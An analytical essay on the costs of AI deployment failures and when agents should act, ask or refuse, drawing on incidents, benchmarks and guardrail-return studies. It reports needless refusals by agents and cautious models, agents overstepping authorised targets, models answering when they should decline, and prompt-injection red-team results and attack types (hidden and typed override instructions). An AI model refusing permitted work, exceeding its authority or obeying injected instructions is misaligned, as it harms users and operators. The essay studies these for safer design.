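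In the newest results, OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, is significantly less likely to take potentially destructive actions in realistic browsing and office settings, including unauthorised transactions, data loss and excessive access. In another test, on difficult or impossible tasks, the earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time without production safeguards, and Astra 0% of the time. Both results are OpenAI's own, and the second doesn't measure how often Astra oversteps on ordinary tasks.

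An agent with more tools can do more damage when it obeys the wrong party. OpenAI warned that prompt injection could have a higher impact on ChatGPT agent than on earlier products because it could use more tools at once. In red-team scenarios with irrelevant instructions in web pages, ChatGPT agent resisted 95% of the time, compared with 89% for the newer version of Operator. But it did worse than Operator on the more dangerous attacks, in which the agent would have to fetch private data before leaking it, resisting 67% of the time compared with 75%. These figures cover the model alone, without the product's other defences.

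When an agent needlessly refuses an errand, the user loses the time it was supposed to save. OpenAI tuned Operator to be especially cautious at launch, and it avoided needless refusals in only 55% of the relevant test cases, compared with 90% for the GPT-4o chatbot. On a separate measure, the later version's rate of needless refusals was 13%, down from 30%. The test cases resemble harmful requests, so few users would have met refusals that often.

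### Health

In health applications, the most serious failure is unsafe advice that someone follows. Patients often can't check the advice and may not notice a mistake until they develop symptoms.

*A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a case report in a journal of the American College of Physicians, describes a 60-year-old man who wanted to remove chloride from his diet. After consulting ChatGPT, he replaced table salt with sodium bromide for three months. He arrived at a hospital convinced that his neighbour was poisoning him, developed hallucinations, stayed for three weeks, and recovered. The report gives no monetary estimate for his illness or hospital stay.

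The man's doctors never saw his conversation with the chatbot. When they asked an older version of ChatGPT what could replace chloride, its answer included bromide without a specific health warning. Bromide can replace chloride in some uses, such as cleaning, so the chatbot may have answered a different question from the one he had in mind. The case shows how much harm a misunderstood answer can do, but we can't conclude from it that the chatbot broke an instruction.

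On Nagaraja and Bahsi's five-step scale for their modelled healthcare system, recoverable harm to one patient is a 3 and serious harm to one patient is a 4. The man suffered serious harm and recovered, so careful raters could disagree about which score applies. Moderate harm to many patients is also a 4. A chatbot that gives the same bad advice to thousands of people therefore can't score higher than one that seriously injures a single person, unless the harm is life-threatening or the whole system fails.

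Health products can also fail without giving advice. Anthropic had a model rate the risk of the tool calls in its sample from 1 (no consequences if something goes wrong) to 10 (substantial harm). Retrieving and displaying patients' medical records averaged 4.4, among the highest scores Anthropic lists. The agents doing this scored only 3.2 for autonomy, so they were mostly following people's instructions. Showing a record to the wrong person is harmful even if the record is accurate, and the disclosure cannot be undone.

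### Legal work

Lawyers who use language models for research sometimes cite nonexistent cases in court filings. Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher, keeps a public database of court decisions that deal with invented citations, and it had passed 500 entries by the end of 2025. The decisions include warnings as well as fines, and many concern people who represented themselves. The database excludes invented citations that a lawyer removed before filing or that no judge noticed.

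The fines are usually modest. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), the case that made the problem famous, a New York judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000. In *Lacey v. State Farm* (2025), however, the special master, a retired judge handling the dispute over evidence, ordered two firms to pay $31,100. A lawyer at one firm had used AI tools to outline a brief, and colleagues at the other built the outline into the filing without checking its citations. About nine of the 27 citations were wrong in some way, and at least two of the cases didn't exist.

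The special master also refused the evidence that the client's side had asked for, so she lost that part of the dispute even though she hadn't used the tools or written the brief. A corrected brief can replace a false one if somebody finds the error before a ruling relies on it. The special master wrote that the brief had almost persuaded him, and that he discovered the problem only when he looked up the cases.

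Invented citations dominate the public record of AI failures in legal work, partly because an opponent can show in a minute that a case doesn't exist. If the model misses a deadline clause in a contract or wrongly summarises a real case, the error is harder to find and may cost the client far more. Such errors are probably more common than the public record shows.

### Payments and finance

Paying the wrong party is the costliest common failure for an agent that controls money. It loses the whole sum at once, and thieves have a reason to keep trying.

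AIXBT, an agent that posts about cryptocurrency, controlled its own wallet. In March 2025, an attacker got into its control panel and queued two messages, and the agent sent out 55.5 ether, then worth about $106,200. Unlike a card payment, which a bank can sometimes reverse, a confirmed blockchain transfer is final, and the project bore the loss. The developer who maintains the agent said nobody had manipulated the model itself.

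The agent followed instructions from someone who had no right to direct it. The messages reached the model through the operator's own channel, so better instruction following wouldn't have helped. Requiring confirmation in the same control panel wouldn't have helped either, because the attacker could have given it. A transfer limit enforced in separate code would have capped the loss.

OpenAI judged some financial tasks too risky for its agents to attempt. It barred Operator from buying or selling shares and trained it to refuse banking transactions. In a test of high-stakes tasks such as transfers between accounts, the newer version of Operator refused 98% of the time, and ChatGPT agent 89%. A user who asks for a transfer from their own account is making a legitimate request, and a refusal leaves them worse off. But because OpenAI has forbidden the action, the agent fails to follow its instructions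 if it complies.

Anthropic's average risk scores are weak evidence that unsupervised trading is safer than deploying bug fixes. In its sample, agents that traded cryptocurrency for profit averaged 7.7 for autonomy and 2.2 for risk, while agents that deployed bug fixes to live web applications averaged 3.6 for risk. Anthropic can't tell whether the trades used real money, and some may have been simulations. It treats the scores as rough comparisons between actions.

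### The cases side by side

| Application | Dominant failure | Case | Known cost | Could anyone undo it? | Who paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer service | Wrong policy stated | Air Canada | C$812 | Yes, with money | Customer, then airline |
| Coding | Scope violation that destroys or exposes data | Replit | Lost time and a refund | Yes, by rollback | User, and Replit in part |
| Browser or computer use | Wrong detail or unapproved final step | Operator's eggs | $31 | Hardly | User |
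| Health | Unsafe advice followed | Bromide poisoning | Three weeks in hospital | Largely, he recovered | Patient and whoever paid for his care |
| Legal work | Invented citation | *Lacey v. State Farm* | $31,100 | In part | Law firms and their client |
| Payments | Payment to the wrong party | AIXBT | $106,200 | No | Operator |

These sums don't give a reliable ranking of the applications, because they depend on which incidents were chosen. The egg case involved a journalist who wrote about it, and a case with a different victim could have put computer use near the top. Using PocketOS instead of Replit as the coding example would have made that row look much worse.

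The last column shows that in five of the six cases, the loss fell first on the person or firm using the product. Air Canada paid only after losing a claim, and the makers of the research tools paid nothing under the order in *Lacey*.

### Testing the five regimes

Abbas and colleagues describe five typical settings, which they call deployment regimes. Each has a binding constraint, the limit that matters most when designing the system, and a failure budget. The last column below adds the incident that comes closest to each regime:

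| Regime | Binding constraint | Failure budget | Closest incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research assistant | Cost per request, fresh evidence | Moderate, as users can often verify | Invented citations |
| Company system on its own servers | Privacy, hardware, maintenance | Low for disclosures and policy violations | Uploaded access token |
| High-volume support that takes actions | Unauthorised actions, load on reviewers | Very low for irreversible actions | AIXBT's transfer |
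| Offline clinical assistant | Privacy, delay, outdated evidence | Extremely low for severe clinical errors | Bromide poisoning |
| General knowledge work | Varied tasks, changes over time | Depends on the task | Operator's mistakes |

The AIXBT agent wasn't a support product, but its transfer was irreversible and made without valid authority, so the framework's advice to separate what a model writes from what it is allowed to do would have applied directly.

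The research assistant fits badly because its moderate budget is based on users' ability to check the answers. Lawyers are better placed than almost anyone to check a citation, but hundreds of filings show that many didn't. A budget should depend on how often users check, which a team can measure, for instance by recording how often they open the cited source.

For high-volume support, Abbas and colleagues put the decisive boundary between generating text and having authority to act, so an assistant might explain a refund without being able to issue one. Air Canada's chatbot could only produce text, but it still cost the airline money because a customer reasonably relied on what it said. The loss was small, at C$812, and withholding that authority does limit the size of a single loss.

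The clinical regime is designed for bounded tools that can refer a case to a clinician. The man who took bromide had used a general chatbot at home. That use falls under general knowledge work, where the budget depends on the task, and nobody had classified his task as clinical. A strict budget for health products does not protect people who ask health questions in other products.

Coding has no regime of its own, although it is the largest use of agents in Anthropic's sample. An agent that edits code and then runs a command on a live database needs a moderate budget for the edits and a very low one for the command. Abbas and colleagues present their regimes as illustrations and don't claim to cover every field. The well-known incidents are too few to confirm or refute the regimes, but the poor fits all arise because each regime sets a budget for a product, while the losses depended on particular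 requests.

### When the label is a poor guide

Abbas and colleagues open their paper with an example that illustrates this point better than their regimes do. An assistant is asked to rewrite a meeting note, look up the current return policy of a supplier that changes it often, and decide whether to take an action on a customer's account. A bad rewrite wastes a minute of the user's time. An outdated policy could lose a shipment, and an unauthorised action could lose the customer's money. All three requests fall under one product label, and a single accuracy figure would average them.

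OpenAI and Anthropic both require their agents to take more care with some actions than others, within one product and often within one task. OpenAI grouped Operator's tasks and actions by the harm they could do and how easily someone could reverse them. Operator can search for shoes without special permission, needs confirmation to buy them, and is not allowed to trade shares. In auto mode, Anthropic's coding agent can freely read files and edit those inside the project, where version control makes changes easy to review. Shell commands and changes elsewhere on the computer go to a classifier first, unless the user has already allowed them with a narrow rule.

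Failures that involve the same type of action can differ in severity depending on the content. An email, for example, could contain a lunch invitation or a customer's medical history. One of Operator's five serious mistakes was setting a reminder with the wrong date, which was serious because the reminder was for medicine, even though setting reminders seems like one of the least risky things an assistant can do.

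## When should the system act, ask or refuse?

A list of permitted actions applies the same rule to a reminder for a haircut as to one for heart medicine. A team can set a finer rule by weighing the burden of asking the user a question against the harm it would prevent.

Suppose the shop's support assistant is about to pay a refund and can first ask a member of staff to approve it. Let p be the probability that the refund is wrong, L the loss if it is, and c the cost of the interruption. A reviewer who catches every error saves the shop pL on average, so the assistant should ask when

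p × L > c, or p > c/L

In the shop's invented accounts, an unauthorised refund costs $150. If an approval takes a minute of staff time worth $0.50, the assistant should ask for one when the chance of an error is above 0.50/150, or 0.33%, and otherwise pay the refund without asking.

The chance of an error varies between refunds, but a team that can't estimate it for each one can start with an average. If the assistant pays 2,000 refunds a month and 20 are wrong, the average is 1%. Asking about all 2,000 would cost $1,000 and prevent $3,000 of losses.

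*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) makes the same comparison for an agent's whole workload. If a is the share of actions that nobody reviews, c the cost of reviewing one action and h the expected harm from an unreviewed one, the average cost per action is

T(a) = c(1 − a) + ha(1 + βa)

The β term accounts for errors that build on earlier unreviewed errors. If β is zero, people should review everything when h is greater than c, and nothing otherwise. If errors build on earlier ones, some review is worthwhile even when h is smaller than c. In the worked example, people should review about a fifth of actions when h is a third of c, and almost all of them when h is 0.8 of c. This is a conceptual model that nobody has fitted to data, and it assumes a review removes all the harm.

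### Reviewers who miss errors

If reviewers catch only a share d of the errors, asking prevents a loss of dpL, and the threshold rises to

p > c/(dL)

Anthropic's 2026 study of permission prompts in its coding agent gives a low figure for d. A research vendor paid 1,053 professional testers to do coding work and approve the agent's actions by hand. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one prompt. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what, and the command didn't run if they approved it. They stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%, while Anthropic's automatic check stopped 937 of the same commands, or 89%.

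With a reviewer who catches 13.6% of bad refunds, the shop's threshold rises from 0.33% to about 2.5%. Asking about all 2,000 refunds would still cost $1,000 but prevent only about $410 of losses.

The testers stopped about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. At those rates, the shop's threshold would rise from 2% to 6.7%. If fatigue explains the drop, a question costs more than fifty cents, because each one also makes the person a little worse at judging the next.

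A tired reviewer also adds little to a good automatic check. The check let 116 commands through, and the testers stopped six of those.

The shop's staff might do better than 13.6%. The testers worked in an environment built for the study, where a bad command couldn't damage their own code, and people probably check more carefully when their own code is at risk. Anthropic was also testing its own product. The test commands were all dangerous, so the study doesn't show how many harmless commands the testers or the check would have stopped.

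People seem to pay more attention to some questions than to others. In ordinary use, they approve 97% of the agent's permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans it presents. These figures don't measure vigilance directly, because most prompts concern harmless commands and people may reject a plan as a matter of taste. Still, a plan requires one decision about a whole task, and I expect people to think harder about that than about their fiftieth shell command.

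The content of the question probably matters too. *Designing for Doubt* (2026) recommends that an agent prepare everything, state exactly what it will do and what will change, and then ask for approval. Unlike "Are you sure?", a question such as "Refund $85 to Maria Lopez for order 1182, delivered 40 days ago?" gives a reviewer details to check. The paper also recommends using policy tied to specific tools to define which actions are high-impact, because a model would have to guess from the wording of the request.

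Even a poor reviewer is worth consulting when the loss is large enough. If a mistake would cost $1 million and the reviewer catches 5% of mistakes, a fifty-cent question pays for itself once the chance of a mistake exceeds one in 100,000. Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. But a reviewer who catches 5% of mistakes leaves 95% of the expected loss in place, so the team also needs other protection.

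### Searching first, and waiting for an answer

The harm done by an interruption also depends on what else the agent and the reviewer could be doing. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) models several agents that share one person. It assigns separate penalties to notifying the person, the time the person spends answering, each search an agent makes, and each period a task remains unfinished.

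In their running example, agents handle purchases for a manager. One of them doesn't know the longest acceptable delivery time, which may appear in earlier orders. Suppose the records contain the answer with probability g, and each search then finds it with probability α. After k failed searches, the chance that the next one succeeds is

q = gα(1 − α)ᵏ ÷ (1 − g + g(1 − α)ᵏ)

Suppose there is a 60% chance that the answer is there to be found (g = 0.6), and each search has a 50% chance of finding it if it is (α = 0.5). The first search then has a 30% chance of success. If each search fails, the chance falls to 21% for the second, 14% for the third and 8% for the fourth. Each failure makes it less likely that the answer is there, so at some point the agent should stop looking and ask. An agent with other work to do may be better off asking sooner, because it can do that work while it waits.

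With several agents, the best moment to ask also depends on which agents' questions are already waiting. In 864 synthetic cases, a policy that estimates how much pairs of tasks delay each other reduced average cost by 18% to 31% compared with three standard rules for when to ask. The model assumes that the person always answers correctly, which is doubtful given that testers approved 86% of dangerous commands.

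If one of the shop's staff approves refunds for dozens of conversations, c will be higher on a busy afternoon than on a quiet morning, so the threshold should rise and fall with the queue. Wang and colleagues mention that OpenTable, a restaurant booking service, can adjust its customer-service agents' escalation thresholds when staffing is tight.

### When refusing costs less than asking

The assistant can also decline to pay the refund and hand the whole case to staff. If the shop owed the refund, that is a needless refusal, which costs $6 in the shop's accounts. If the shop didn't owe it, declining was right and costs nothing. With R for the cost of a needless refusal, the expected costs of the three options are:

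- act: pL
- ask: c + (1 − d)pL
- refuse: (1 − p)R

This assumes that reviewers never reject a refund the shop owes and that staff who take over a case decide it correctly. The table shows which option is cheapest when L is $150, c is $0.50 and R is $6.

| Share of bad refunds the reviewer catches | Act if the chance of error is | Ask if it is | Refuse if it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | below 0.33% | 0.33% to 92% | above 92% |
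| 50% | below 0.67% | 0.67% to 6.8% | above 6.8% |
| 13.6% | below 2.5% | 2.5% to 4.1% | above 4.1% |
| 5% | below 3.8% | never | above 3.8% |

As reviewers get worse, the range in which asking is the best option shrinks and then disappears. Comparing the three costs shows that asking is never the cheapest option unless

d > c × (1/R + 1/L)

which is 8.7% for the shop. Anthropic's testers began their sessions well above that figure and fell below it after 50 prompts. A shop whose staff approve refunds all day could therefore do better by letting the assistant pay the safe ones and having staff handle the doubtful ones from the start.

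A needless refusal costs little here because staff can take over. If the shop had no staff at night and lost $40 for each customer turned away then, the assistant should refuse only when the chance of an error is above about 21% (40/190). That threshold would be higher if the assistant could ask someone a question.

*Proactive Service Agents* (2026) lists slightly different options: stay silent, ask, assist or act. Assisting means offering something the person can reject, such as a draft. For example, the assistant could fill in the refund form and leave it for staff to submit. The framework adds up benefits and costs, including those of interruptions and wrong actions. It also limits the probability that a loss exceeds a set amount, which works like a failure budget.

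### Answering or declining a question

Often the system has nobody to ask and must either answer a question or decline it. *UtilityBench* (Lei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tests this choice with 15,000 items. Half have a verifiable answer and come from 17 existing tests in fields such as medicine, law and coding. The other half have no proper answer, for instance because a premise is false or a fact is missing, so the model should refuse.

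A correct answer or a justified refusal earns one point. A wrong answer costs L points, which vary from item to item, and a needless refusal costs C points. If a question has an answer and the model is right with probability p, answering earns p − (1 − p)L on average, while refusing earns −C. Answering is at least as good when

p ≥ (L − C)/(1 + L)

The table gives the confidence a model needs. C is 2 in the main results.

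| Cost of a wrong answer (L) | C = 0 | C = 2 | C = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.67 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.91 | 0.73 | 0.18 |
| 50 | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.82 |

When L and C are both 2, the model should answer even if it is sure to be wrong, because a refusal carries the same penalty as a wrong answer.

The rule applies only to questions that have an answer, and a model can't always tell. If there is a chance r that an answer exists, the same comparison gives

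p ≥ 1/r − (1 + C)/(1 + L)

where p is now the chance of being right if an answer exists. With L at 10 and C at 2, a 10% doubt about whether the question has an answer raises the threshold from 0.73 to 0.84.

The shop can use its dollar losses instead of points. A wrong policy statement costs it $40 and a needless refusal $6. The $6 already includes lost sales, so a correct answer counts as zero. The assistant should state the policy if it is at least 85% sure, because (1 − p) × 40 is then at most 6.

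### Accurate models that answer too much

Lei and colleagues tested 20 models. Their overall score runs from 0 for the worst possible responses to 1 for the best. They start by refusing every question, put back the model's own responses a few at a time, answers before refusals, and average the points along the way. Five of the models show the pattern:

| Model | Correct on answerable questions | Refused when it should | Utility score |
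|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 61.7% | 91.9% | 0.823 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 70.0% | 81.9% | 0.779 |
| GPT-5 | 60.8% | 79.6% | 0.735 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 75.0% | 62.4% | 0.730 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 59.8% | 59.5% | 0.635 |

GPT-5.6 Sol answered more questions correctly than any other model, but its utility was slightly lower than GPT-5's because it also answered many questions it should have refused. One question was about the best treatment for a 51-year-old woman with trembling hands and included no diagnosis. Sol chose propranolol, a common treatment for one kind of tremor, while Gemini 3.6 Flash declined to answer. But Gemini also declined to define hearsay, a standard legal term, and to name what two cocktails have in common, even though both were described as cocktails in the text it was given.

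The ranking depends heavily on the mix of questions, and half of them require a refusal. Most of a shop's customers ask questions that have an answer, so a team choosing a model for the support assistant should give the first column more weight than the benchmark does.

More reasoning had mixed effects on utility. Lei and colleagues ran the main comparison with reasoning off or at its lowest setting, and then switched it on for four models. All four got more answers right but refused less often when they should have. For GPT-5.6 Luna, utility rose from 0.699 to 0.732 at both the low and the high setting. For MiMo V2.5, correct answers rose from 60% to 74%, but justified refusals fell from 82% to 58%, and utility dropped from 0.748 to 0.691. Utility hardly changed for the other two models. So a team that turns up the reasoning effort should test refusals again.

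### Where the costs come from

Other models supplied the value of L for each item. They saw four items at a time and picked the one where a wrong answer would do the most harm to an ordinary adult who relied on it, and the one where it would do the least. A statistical model turned these choices into a scale, with a median of 2 and values from 0.07 to about 105.

The scale's ratios are weaker evidence than its order. They reflect how consistently the judges chose one item over another, not how much worse an error would be. If every judge agrees that a wrong train time is slightly worse than a wrong film title, the ratio between the two errors can be large.

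To check the order, 25 graduate students judged 1,500 of the items in the same way. The correlation between their ranking and the models' was 0.71, where 1 is perfect agreement. That is good enough to sort questions into rough groups, but it doesn't show that an L of 50 is five times as bad as an L of 10.

The median of 2 is also a choice. Lei and colleagues justify it with the finding that people weigh losses of money about twice as heavily as gains, but that finding describes how people feel about gambles, not how much harm a wrong answer does. If they had set the median at 4 and kept C at 2, the model would need 40% confidence on the median question instead of none.

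Lei and colleagues assigned the same penalty to every needless refusal, whatever the question. They derived it from a shared budget for follow-up requests, in which each needless refusal uses one unit. A fixed penalty makes sense for staff time, but less sense for the person refused, who loses more if the question was whether two medicines are safe together than if it was about cocktails.

The ranking of models changes little when C is between 0.5 and 4, starts to shift noticeably at 8, and has changed substantially by 16. Cautious models like Gemini 3.5 Flash do best when refusals are penalised lightly, and Sol gains when they are penalised heavily. A team should therefore work out its own C before using the ranking to choose a model.

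### Can the model apply the threshold itself?

A team could state in the system prompt how bad each outcome would be and let the model decide when to refuse. Wang, Zhou and colleagues tested this in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026). They told models that a correct answer earned one point, a refusal earned nothing, and a wrong answer lost between 0.1 and 100 points. With a penalty of 100, a model should answer only if it is at least 99% sure. The models kept answering almost everything, even when the prompt told them to use their confidence to decide.

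The researchers then applied the threshold themselves, using the confidence each model had stated. On a set of very hard questions with penalties of 10 or more, this improved the average score of all ten models in the results table. GPT-5-nano's rose from −0.69 to almost zero. But every score stayed below zero, the score a program would get by refusing every question, because the models' stated confidence was too high. Gemini 3 Flash's, for example, was off by about 50 percentage points on average.

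Other experiments are less clear-cut. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) describes one in which frontier models refused more as the penalty grew, though not by the right amount. In other work it reviews, behaviour depended more on how the prompt offered the option to refuse than on the size of the penalty. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) argues that confidence does influence refusals, and estimates the confidence level at which a model is equally likely to answer or refuse. These findings are compatible if models have their own thresholds and a stated penalty moves them only a little.

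UtilityBench supports the same conclusion. Instructing models to answer only when they had enough information and confidence raised utility by 0.07 to 0.13 for all four models tested. Instructing them to weigh the consequences of an error worked better than this for DeepSeek V4 Flash but worse for the other three, and had almost no effect on Qwen3.7 Plus, one of those three.

I would therefore keep the threshold in ordinary code. The team can compare the assistant's stated confidence with how often its answers are right. If the answers it calls 95% certain are right only 80% of the time, the code should treat 95% as 80%. Because that is below the shop's threshold of 85%, the code should send those cases to staff.

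### More effort where errors cost more

A system that is unsure can also use more computation before it acts. The rule for asking still applies, with c as the price of the extra computation. For a $150 refund, a second attempt that costs $0.05 is worth making if it cuts the chance of an error by more than about 0.03 percentage points.

He, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Errors Are Equal*, study how to divide a fixed amount of extra computing among programming tasks. They give each task one of three severity levels:

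- 0: a cosmetic failure, such as wrong formatting or a bad log message
- 1: a contained failure, such as a wrong return value or a crash in an unusual case
- 2: silent data corruption, a security bypass, an irreversible deletion, or a wrong result that other software uses before anyone notices.

Extra computing should go to the tasks with the highest score, which is severity multiplied by the improvement in the chance of success. A severity 2 task whose chance rises by 10 percentage points scores 0.2, and a severity 1 task whose chance rises by 50 points scores 0.5, so the milder task should come first. But nobody could predict the improvement before running the task, so the practical method ranks tasks by predicted severity alone.

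The main experiment used stored results from 16 coding systems on 300 real bug reports. A quarter of the tasks went to the four strongest systems and the rest to the four weakest. Sending the most severe tasks to the strong systems gave a severity-weighted loss about 9% lower than choosing tasks at random and 21.8% lower than sending the hardest ones. Choosing by difficulty did worse than choosing at random because even the strong systems failed at most of the hardest tasks. Overall accuracy hardly changed, at 18%, but success on level 2 tasks rose from 19% to 51%.

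A second experiment gave a single Claude Sonnet 4.5 agent eight attempts at some tasks and one at the others, rather than switching to a stronger system. Choosing which tasks got eight attempts by severity again cut the loss by about 10% compared with choosing at random. A task counted as solved if any attempt succeeded, so a product would also need a way to recognise the successful attempt. Letting the agent reason for longer brought no consistent improvement.

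These weights treat a corrupted database as only twice as bad as a wrong return value, and a cosmetic failure as harmless. With weights of 1, 3 and 10, which seem closer to real losses, the advantage over random choice in the main experiment grows to about 13%.

### Judging severity in advance

All this requires judging severity before the work begins. A small model, Qwen2.5-7B, read only the bug reports and identified 39 of the 44 tasks that a judge with access to the correct fix had rated level 2. It rated none of the 44 level 0. It also rated 45 milder tasks level 2, so more than half of its level 2 ratings were false alarms. These waste computing but do no other harm.

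That result looks better than it is, because the judge with access to the fix was the same small model. Claude Sonnet 4.5, reading the same reports, found only 23 of the 44. A DeepSeek judge placed 55% of the tasks at level 2, compared with Qwen's 15%. Severity can't help much in choosing between tasks when nearly all of them count as severe.

The software's maintainers provide a more independent check. They had copied the fix into older versions of the software for 8% of level 0 tasks, 21% of level 1 tasks and 42% of level 2 tasks. Maintainers don't usually do this for trivial bugs, so the labels do seem to reflect how important the bugs are. Part of the trend comes from differences between projects, though, since some never update their older versions.

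Routing by severity doesn't suit every kind of work. On a set of mathematics problems, stronger models helped most with the hardest ones, so routing by difficulty worked better until the costliest errors were somewhere between 10 and 30 times as expensive as the cheapest. On a set of financial questions, the stronger models were hardly any better than the cheap one, so it made little difference which questions were sent to them.

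Severity also depends on where the code will run. He and colleagues had two models rate the severity of 100 of the bugs in four settings, on a scale from 0 to 100. DeepSeek's average rating was 23 for a hobby project, 51 for a payment service and 65 for an industrial control system. Only 36% of the bugs in the most severe quarter for the hobby project were also in the most severe quarter for the control system. A team that uses one coding agent in two products therefore needs to rate its tasks separately for each product.

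## Which guardrails are worth what they cost?

The shop is considering a guardrail against wrong policy statements. An automatic check would compare each reply with the shop's policy pages before the customer sees it, and send doubtful cases to staff. The check is worth buying if it prevents more loss than it causes:

net gain = loss prevented − wrong blocks − running cost − delay

For a month with N conversations, that is

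G = N(dpL − wR) − K − T

where p is the failure rate, L the loss per failure, d the share of failures the check catches, w the share of conversations it wrongly stops, and R the cost of a wrong block. K is the monthly running cost and T the monthly cost of making customers wait.

In the shop's accounts, 300 wrong policy statements a month cost $40 each, or $12,000. Suppose the check catches 80% of them, costs $1,000 a month to run and wrongly stops 1% of conversations. It prevents $9,600 of losses, but its 1,000 wrong blocks cost $6,000, at the same $6 each as any other needless refusal. If the delay costs nothing, the shop gains $2,600 a month.

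If the check wrongly blocks 2% of conversations, the shop loses $3,400 a month, even though the check catches as many wrong statements as before. The shop breaks even at (9,600 − 1,000)/6, or 1,433 wrong blocks, which is about 1.4% of conversations. If a vendor quotes only the 80% catch rate, the shop can't tell whether the check is worth buying.

Two smaller costs could use up most of the gain. When the check stops a wrong answer, the customer still needs a right one. If staff supply it for the same $6, the 240 correct stops cost $1,440 and the gain falls to $1,160. If the check also adds two seconds to each conversation, and the shop prices a second of waiting at half a cent, the delay costs another $1,000 and the gain falls to $160.

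Running the check less often helps more than making it slightly better. Suppose only a quarter of conversations contain a policy statement, and the shop checks only those. The check can still catch the same 240 errors, but it makes 250 wrong blocks and costs perhaps $250 to run. The gain rises from $2,600 to $7,850, before counting handovers and delay.

### The barge case

American courts use a similar comparison to decide whether somebody was careless. In January 1944 the barge Anna C, loaded with flour, broke loose in New York Harbor and sank while its attendant was ashore. Judge Learned Hand (1947), in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co*, had to decide whether the owner shared the blame for leaving it unattended. LSD.law's *United States v. Carroll Towing Co*, a summary for law students, gives the test as

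B < PL

where B is the burden of a precaution, P the probability of harm without it, and L the size of the harm. Anyone who omits a precaution that satisfies the inequality is negligent. The court held the barge's owner partly responsible, because keeping the attendant aboard during working hours would have been a small burden compared with the expected harm.

A guardrail prevents only the failures it catches, so the shop should compare B with dPL instead of PL. It should also count wrong blocks as part of B. At 1% wrong blocks, B is $7,000 a month and dPL is $9,600, so leaving out the guardrail could look careless. At 2%, B is $13,000, so leaving out the guardrail is reasonable. Courts rarely have figures this precise, and they would also count the customers' losses. A shop that leaves those losses out of L could reject a guardrail that a court would expect it to have.

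### Returns of 9.83, 5.97 and 0.05

Moulton, O’Brien and Hastings (2025), in *Quantifying Return on Security Controls in LLM Systems*, put prices on three real guardrails. They built a question-answering service on a small DeepSeek model with 1.5 billion parameters and gave it 100,000 lines of invented names and social security numbers to search. Then they attacked it with Garak, an automated testing tool, using five kinds of attack:

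- requests for personal data
- instructions hidden in the text that the service retrieves
- instructions typed by the attacker that try to override the service's own
- prompts that make the model repeat the attacker's text (divergence)
- prompts written by a second model to provoke failures (attack generation).

The tests were repeated with each guardrail in turn. Access control kept the personal records out of the search. Redaction used Microsoft's Presidio software to find and replace names and numbers in retrieved text before the model read it. An output filter, NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails, compared each finished answer with a policy file.

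Moulton and colleagues used Laplace's rule to turn the counts into probabilities of success, then ran 10,000 simulated attacks for each combination of attack and guardrail. Each simulated attack succeeded at random with that probability, and each success drew its loss from a triangular distribution, which is defined by a lowest, a most likely and a highest value. For a leak of personal data, these were $5,000, $50,000 and $500,000, based on IBM's 2024 report on data breaches. The average of a triangular distribution is the average of its three values, here $185,000. Multiplying by the 98% chance of success gives about $181,000, which is close to the simulated result in the table.

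| Attack | Successes with no guardrail | Expected loss with no guardrail | With access control | With redaction | With output filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal data | 50 of 50 | $181,223 | $3,157 | $3,685 | $180,077 |
| Hidden instructions | 160 of 160 | $73,310 | $8,856 | $73,043 | $73,048 |
| Typed instructions | 500 of 500 | $53,718 | $94 | $53,682 | $53,613 |
| Divergence | 138 of 180 | $2,863 | $3,021 | $2,807 | $2,894 |
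| Attack generation | 1 of 25 | $2,598 | $3,838 | $1,208 | $2,624 |
| Total | | $313,712 | $18,966 | $134,425 | $312,256 |

The return on control is the reduction in expected loss divided by the guardrail's cost, which the study sets at $30,000 for each of the three. Access control returned $9.83 per dollar, redaction $5.97 and the output filter $0.05.

Even the filter's five-cent return is probably due to chance in the simulation, because multiplying the probabilities by the average losses gives a return just below zero. The filter stopped none of the attacks on personal data and none of the hidden or typed instructions. Attack generation succeeded once, as before, and divergence succeeded slightly more often (143 times instead of 138). But the study tested only one configuration, and according to the study, more tuning or broader policies might help. The result is a reason to test a filter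 before installing it, but it doesn't show that output filters in general are worthless.

The returns of the other two guardrails depend on how weak the unprotected service was. If the typed instructions had succeeded 1% of the time instead of every time, the expected loss from them would have been about $540, so access control could have saved at most that much instead of $53,600.

Newer models differ widely in this respect. In the prompt-injection tests that Trajectory Labs ran for Anthropic in 2026, attacks succeeded 0.09% of the time on average against the latest Claude models with no permission checks. Against GPT-5.6 Sol with full access they succeeded 19.03% of the time, and OpenAI's automatic review cut that to 5.83%. For those attacks, a check has a lot left to prevent on one model and almost nothing on the other. (Anthropic paid for the comparison, and the test left out some safeguards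 built into both companies' browser products.)

Moulton and colleagues also compare amounts that cover different periods. The $313,712 is the loss from one attempt at each of the five attacks, while the $30,000 is an annual cost. The return is therefore 9.83 only if there is one such round of attacks a year. With one round a month, it would be 118. Access control would break even at one round about every ten years, so it is a good purchase for almost any service that holds such records and is as easy to attack as this one.

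The ranking depends on the guardrails having equal prices. If redaction cost $10,000 instead of $30,000, its return would be 17.9 and it would rank above access control. Access control would still save the service more, at $265,000 after its own cost, compared with $169,000 for redaction. A team that can afford only one guardrail should compare the net savings.

The calculation omits legitimate requests that get blocked. The study made the records unavailable to every request, so an employee with a good reason to look one up would have failed too. That is fine if nobody needs the records, but in that case the service had no reason to hold them. Elsewhere, the paper also describes access control as refusing some requests before they reach the model. It doesn't separate the effect of these refusals from that of hiding the records, so it is unclear why hiding them would have stopped all 500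 typed instructions.

### Fewer wrong blocks, more misses

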